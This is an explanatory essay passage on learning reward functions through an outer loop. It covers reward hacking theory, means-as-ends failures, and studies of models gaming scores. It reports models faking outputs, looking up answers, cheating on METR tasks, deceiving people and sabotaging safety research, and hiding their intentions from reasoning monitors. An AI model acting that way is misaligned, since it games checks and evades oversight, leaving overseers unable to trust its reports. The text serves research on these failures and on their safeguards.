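In the earlier example with two updates, the policy ends at θ₂ = 0.75η, so the outer loop converges to η ≈ 2.67, which brings the policy to the designer's target of 2. If the designer enters 2.5 as the target by mistake, the outer loop converges to η = 2.5/0.75 ≈ 3.33 instead, and the policy ends at 2.5, off by the full error of 0.5. The designer can't detect the mistake from the meta-gradient, because it falls to zero at 3.33 just as it would have at 2.67 with the correct target.

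A correct target doesn't protect a designer who reuses the reward with a different amount of training:

| Target in the outcome measure | Learned η | Policy after two updates | Policy after training to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 2.5 (mistaken) | 3.33 | 2.5 | 3.33 |

The mistaken target leaves the learner 0.125 below the maximum of the designer's real goal, −½(θ−2)², after two updates. With the correct target, the shortfall is 0.222 if training runs to convergence, so here the extra training does more harm than the error in the measure. The learned η of 2.67 depends on the learner and the length of training, so it doesn't represent the designer's goal.

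### A reward that suits one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the learner. They used a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid world with food and water, and scored 5,196 reward functions by how many steps the agent spent without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the learner and scored them all again. The rank correlation between the scores at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between the scores at two learning rates was 0.11. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a set of 107 reward functions. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13.

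Some of this disagreement is noise, since each score averaged only ten runs. But the largest differences remained when the researchers repeated the experiments. Across 1,000 new runs at each setting, agents using one reward function averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99. This dependence isn't inevitable, since the lifetime rewards of Zheng and colleagues carried over from actor-critic agents to Q-learning, but a designer has to test for it.

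### Means that turn into ends

Learned reward functions often reward intermediate steps, such as drinking in the grid world or fetching the key in Key-Box, because that helps a limited learner. This makes more training risky, since a more capable learner may discover that it can keep collecting the intermediate reward without ever finishing the task.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed that a small error can cause misalignment. Their example, which Van Roy (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, has three states. The agent starts in a common state that is hard to leave, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal, and returns to the start. Suppose leaving the common state takes 98 steps on average and the goal has a reward of 200. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and yields a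 total reward of 199, or 1.99 per step.

Suppose a learned reward assigns 10 to the intermediate state because that state leads to the goal. Completing the cycle then earns 2.1 per step, while waiting in the intermediate state earns 10. The best policy for the learned reward therefore waits there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Any learned reward above 2.02 for the intermediate state, about one percent of the goal's value, has this effect.

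Van Roy describes a similar failure in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward was learned from people's choices between stretches of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder. An outer loop that scored complete games would penalize stopping there, but only if inner training lasted long enough for the agent to start doing it.

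### Why judging outcomes can still help

The usual alternative is to write the reward by hand, and people are bad at that even when the outcome is easy to state. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same grid world. For 53 percent of the submitted rewards, the best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because this was better than being both. The best policy for that reward was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

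*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides the best evidence that a few judgments of outcomes can fix a flawed reward. The designer supplies the reward and a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. The program trains a policy on the reward, and a judge compares whole runs of the two policies. A neural network learns a correction from these comparisons, the program adds it to the reward, and the cycle repeats.

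The correction to the original reward has to stay small where that reward was right. Suppose a run full of reshelving earns the warehouse robot 40 points and an honest run earns 20, but the judge prefers the honest run. The network could fix the ranking by raising the reward for honest shelving or lowering the reward for reshelving. The training loss favors the second fix and keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly.

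The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In one, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a highway on-ramp so that no other traffic could slow them down. On every task, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy. The policy was also at least as good as those from competing methods with the same number of comparisons, including one that learned the whole reward from comparisons without using the designer's version.

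The judge was a program that knew the true reward and made only random errors, so the tests did not include the systematic mistakes that people make. In a task about insulin doses, training for longer on the finished reward eventually made the policy worse, although it did no harm in the tasks about traffic and pandemic restrictions. The method also fits the reward to comparisons instead of differentiating through training, so its success supports judging outcomes in general more than it supports meta-gradients.

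### An imperfect measure under pressure

A designer who writes the reward by hand can use V as an independent check on the trained policy. Once the outer loop optimizes V, a high score on V is no longer an independent check.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize an imperfect measure. They call a measure hackable if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose a person wants a robot to clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and values the three rooms equally. A measure that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A measure that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot always cleans the same rooms.

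The second measure stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1. Cleaning the attic nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day scores 0.9, although the true value rises from 1 to 1.9. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that if action probabilities can vary continuously, two reward functions are safe for each other only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them ranks every policy equally. Neural-network policies vary continuously, so almost any imperfect outcome measure will misrank some of them. If the set of policies is finite and varied enough, there is always a safe measure that differs from the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition on how varied the policies must be.

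This definition counts a measure as hackable even if it misranks only policies that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable measure is far from guaranteed to cause problems. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes a definition that requires the trained policy to do worse on the true objective than some base policy.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often the problem occurs by optimizing imperfect rewards with increasing force in thousands of small simulated environments. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. Both rewards usually rise at first because there are many ways to improve a random policy. Once the policy reaches a limit, for instance when it already takes a good action every time, further gains require trade-offs, and optimizing the imperfect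 reward may lead to the wrong ones. The 19.3 percent depends on how flawed the sampled rewards were, so it can't be used to predict the rate for a real system.

### Different rewards with the same outcome

Even a perfect outcome measure may not determine the reward. In the example with two updates, suppose the learned reward also has an adjustable strength k, making it −½k(θ−η)². Each update then moves the policy by a fraction 0.5k of its remaining distance to η.

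| Strength k | η | Policy after two updates | Policy after training to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.57 | 2 | 4.57 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three rewards get the highest possible score, so the outer loop does not select for the last one, the only one that matches the designer's goal. The reward it finds depends on where it starts.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this ambiguity for rewards learned from demonstrations and comparisons. Some of it remains even with unlimited data. It is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, rewards that differ only by a potential have the same optimal policies, so the difference doesn't matter when the designer wants an optimal policy. But the data do not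 constrain the reward at all for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If the warehouse robot can never leave the building during training, rewards of 100 and −100 for leaving produce the same behavior there, but different behavior once someone leaves a door open.

Even a correct reward function leaves the policy's goal underdetermined, because the model learns about the function only from the rewards it receives in training. Two goals that earn the same rewards in training fit equally well, even if they would lead the model to act differently elsewhere. For example, a model might learn the goal of completing the task or the goal of having a high number in the memory location that stores the reward. If it never gets a chance to change that memory during training, both goals earn the same rewards. Having the outer loop score more situations reduces this ambiguity only for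 those situations.

The essay *Reward Function Design* applies this to misconduct that nobody detects. A reward based on visible behavior penalizes lying only when someone notices, so it scores a model that avoids getting caught as highly as an honest one. The essay predicts, without experimental evidence, that such rewards eventually lead to scheming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports related evidence from Anthropic, which found that learning to cheat in training made models much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so an outcome measure based on chats would have missed what remained.

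### Scores that current models exploit

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a small error in a reward through several of its models. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the personality, although the reward applied only to those with it. The text OpenAI used to train a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many more mentions.

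Cheating on tests is a bigger problem for an outer loop than the goblins, which did little harm, because success on tests is a common outcome measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could get a high score by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarize a set of articles, but one of the files was empty, and the scoring program checked only that every answer had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then invented a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model in the study exploited most of the settings at least occasionally.

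The study also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. The increase was much larger in coding settings, perhaps because much of the training involved code. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater inclination, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

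Reward hacking rates vary widely between models and tests. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, had a rate of 0.6 percent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this difference suggestive evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit a different outcome measure.

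More recent coding models also look for answers instead of working them out. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of its successful attempts. In November 2026, Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* gave models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the history of the code and then in its underlying storage and elsewhere on the computer. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers.

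None of these studies used an outer loop to learn a reward, but they show what an outer loop would select for if it relied on such scores. Suppose a policy trained on one reward solves 50 percent of the validation tasks honestly, while a policy trained on a second reward solves 40 percent honestly and looks up the answers to another 30 percent. The outer loop selects the second reward because it scores 70 percent, although it produces the policy that is worse at programming.

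### Safeguards with some evidence

A designer can keep some measures out of the outer loop and use them only as checks. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, used separate validation examples to detect overfitting to their small target sets. New examples are not enough if they share the original measure's fault. If placements on shelves are the wrong thing to count, the designer will find the problem by counting the parcels left in the bay, not by counting placements in a second warehouse. A check also becomes much less useful once it is part of the score. Rogero describes experiments in which developers trained models against a monitor that read the models' reasoning, and the models learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. To test whether a reward suits only one kind of learner, a designer can train several kinds on the finished reward, as Booth and colleagues did.

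The repair experiments support limiting the form of the reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the terms that kept the correction small, results became less stable and the true reward fell on all four tasks. But a limited reward can still be wrong, and the cleaning robot example shows that leaving something out of a reward can itself make it hackable. A designer can also limit the policy by penalizing it for moving away from a trusted one, but this depends on having a good policy to stay near. On the same four tasks, where the reference policies were weak, such penalties did worse than repairing the reward.

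Early stopping has the clearest guarantee. In Karwowski and colleagues' method, the designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the imperfect reward and the true one. At an angle of zero, the two rank all policies identically. Training stops when the imperfect reward rises too slowly relative to the change in the policy's behavior. With a limit of 30 degrees, the cutoff is half of the steepest possible rate, because sin 30° = 0.5. If training continued past that point, at least one reward within the limit would fall.

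This rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but stopping cautiously also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. The underlying theorem applies to any two policies, so a designer could in principle use it to compare successive policies from an outer loop whenever V is an average return. But this requires estimating how often each policy takes each action in each situation, which is difficult in a large environment. *Reward Function Design* discusses the related idea of no longer updating a future AI system's motivations after a set time, so that they don't fit a flawed reward too closely. The essay describes this simple version as too crude and predicts that more selective limits on the updates would help against reward hacking but also create different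 alignment problems.

Human reviewers find problems that scores don't show, if they look at more than the best results. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluator METR reports that it first inspected only the unusually high-scoring runs of OpenAI's model o3 on a set of research tasks. It then read every run for the three kinds of task where it had found cheating, and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A failed attempt doesn't raise V, so an outer loop's scores wouldn't show the cheating until the model became good enough to succeed.

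Review can also be slow. OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's verbal habits in November 2025, after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A researcher who had noticed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins asked to include them, but the increase in mentions did not seem alarming then. OpenAI traced it to the reward only after releasing GPT-5.4 several months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.
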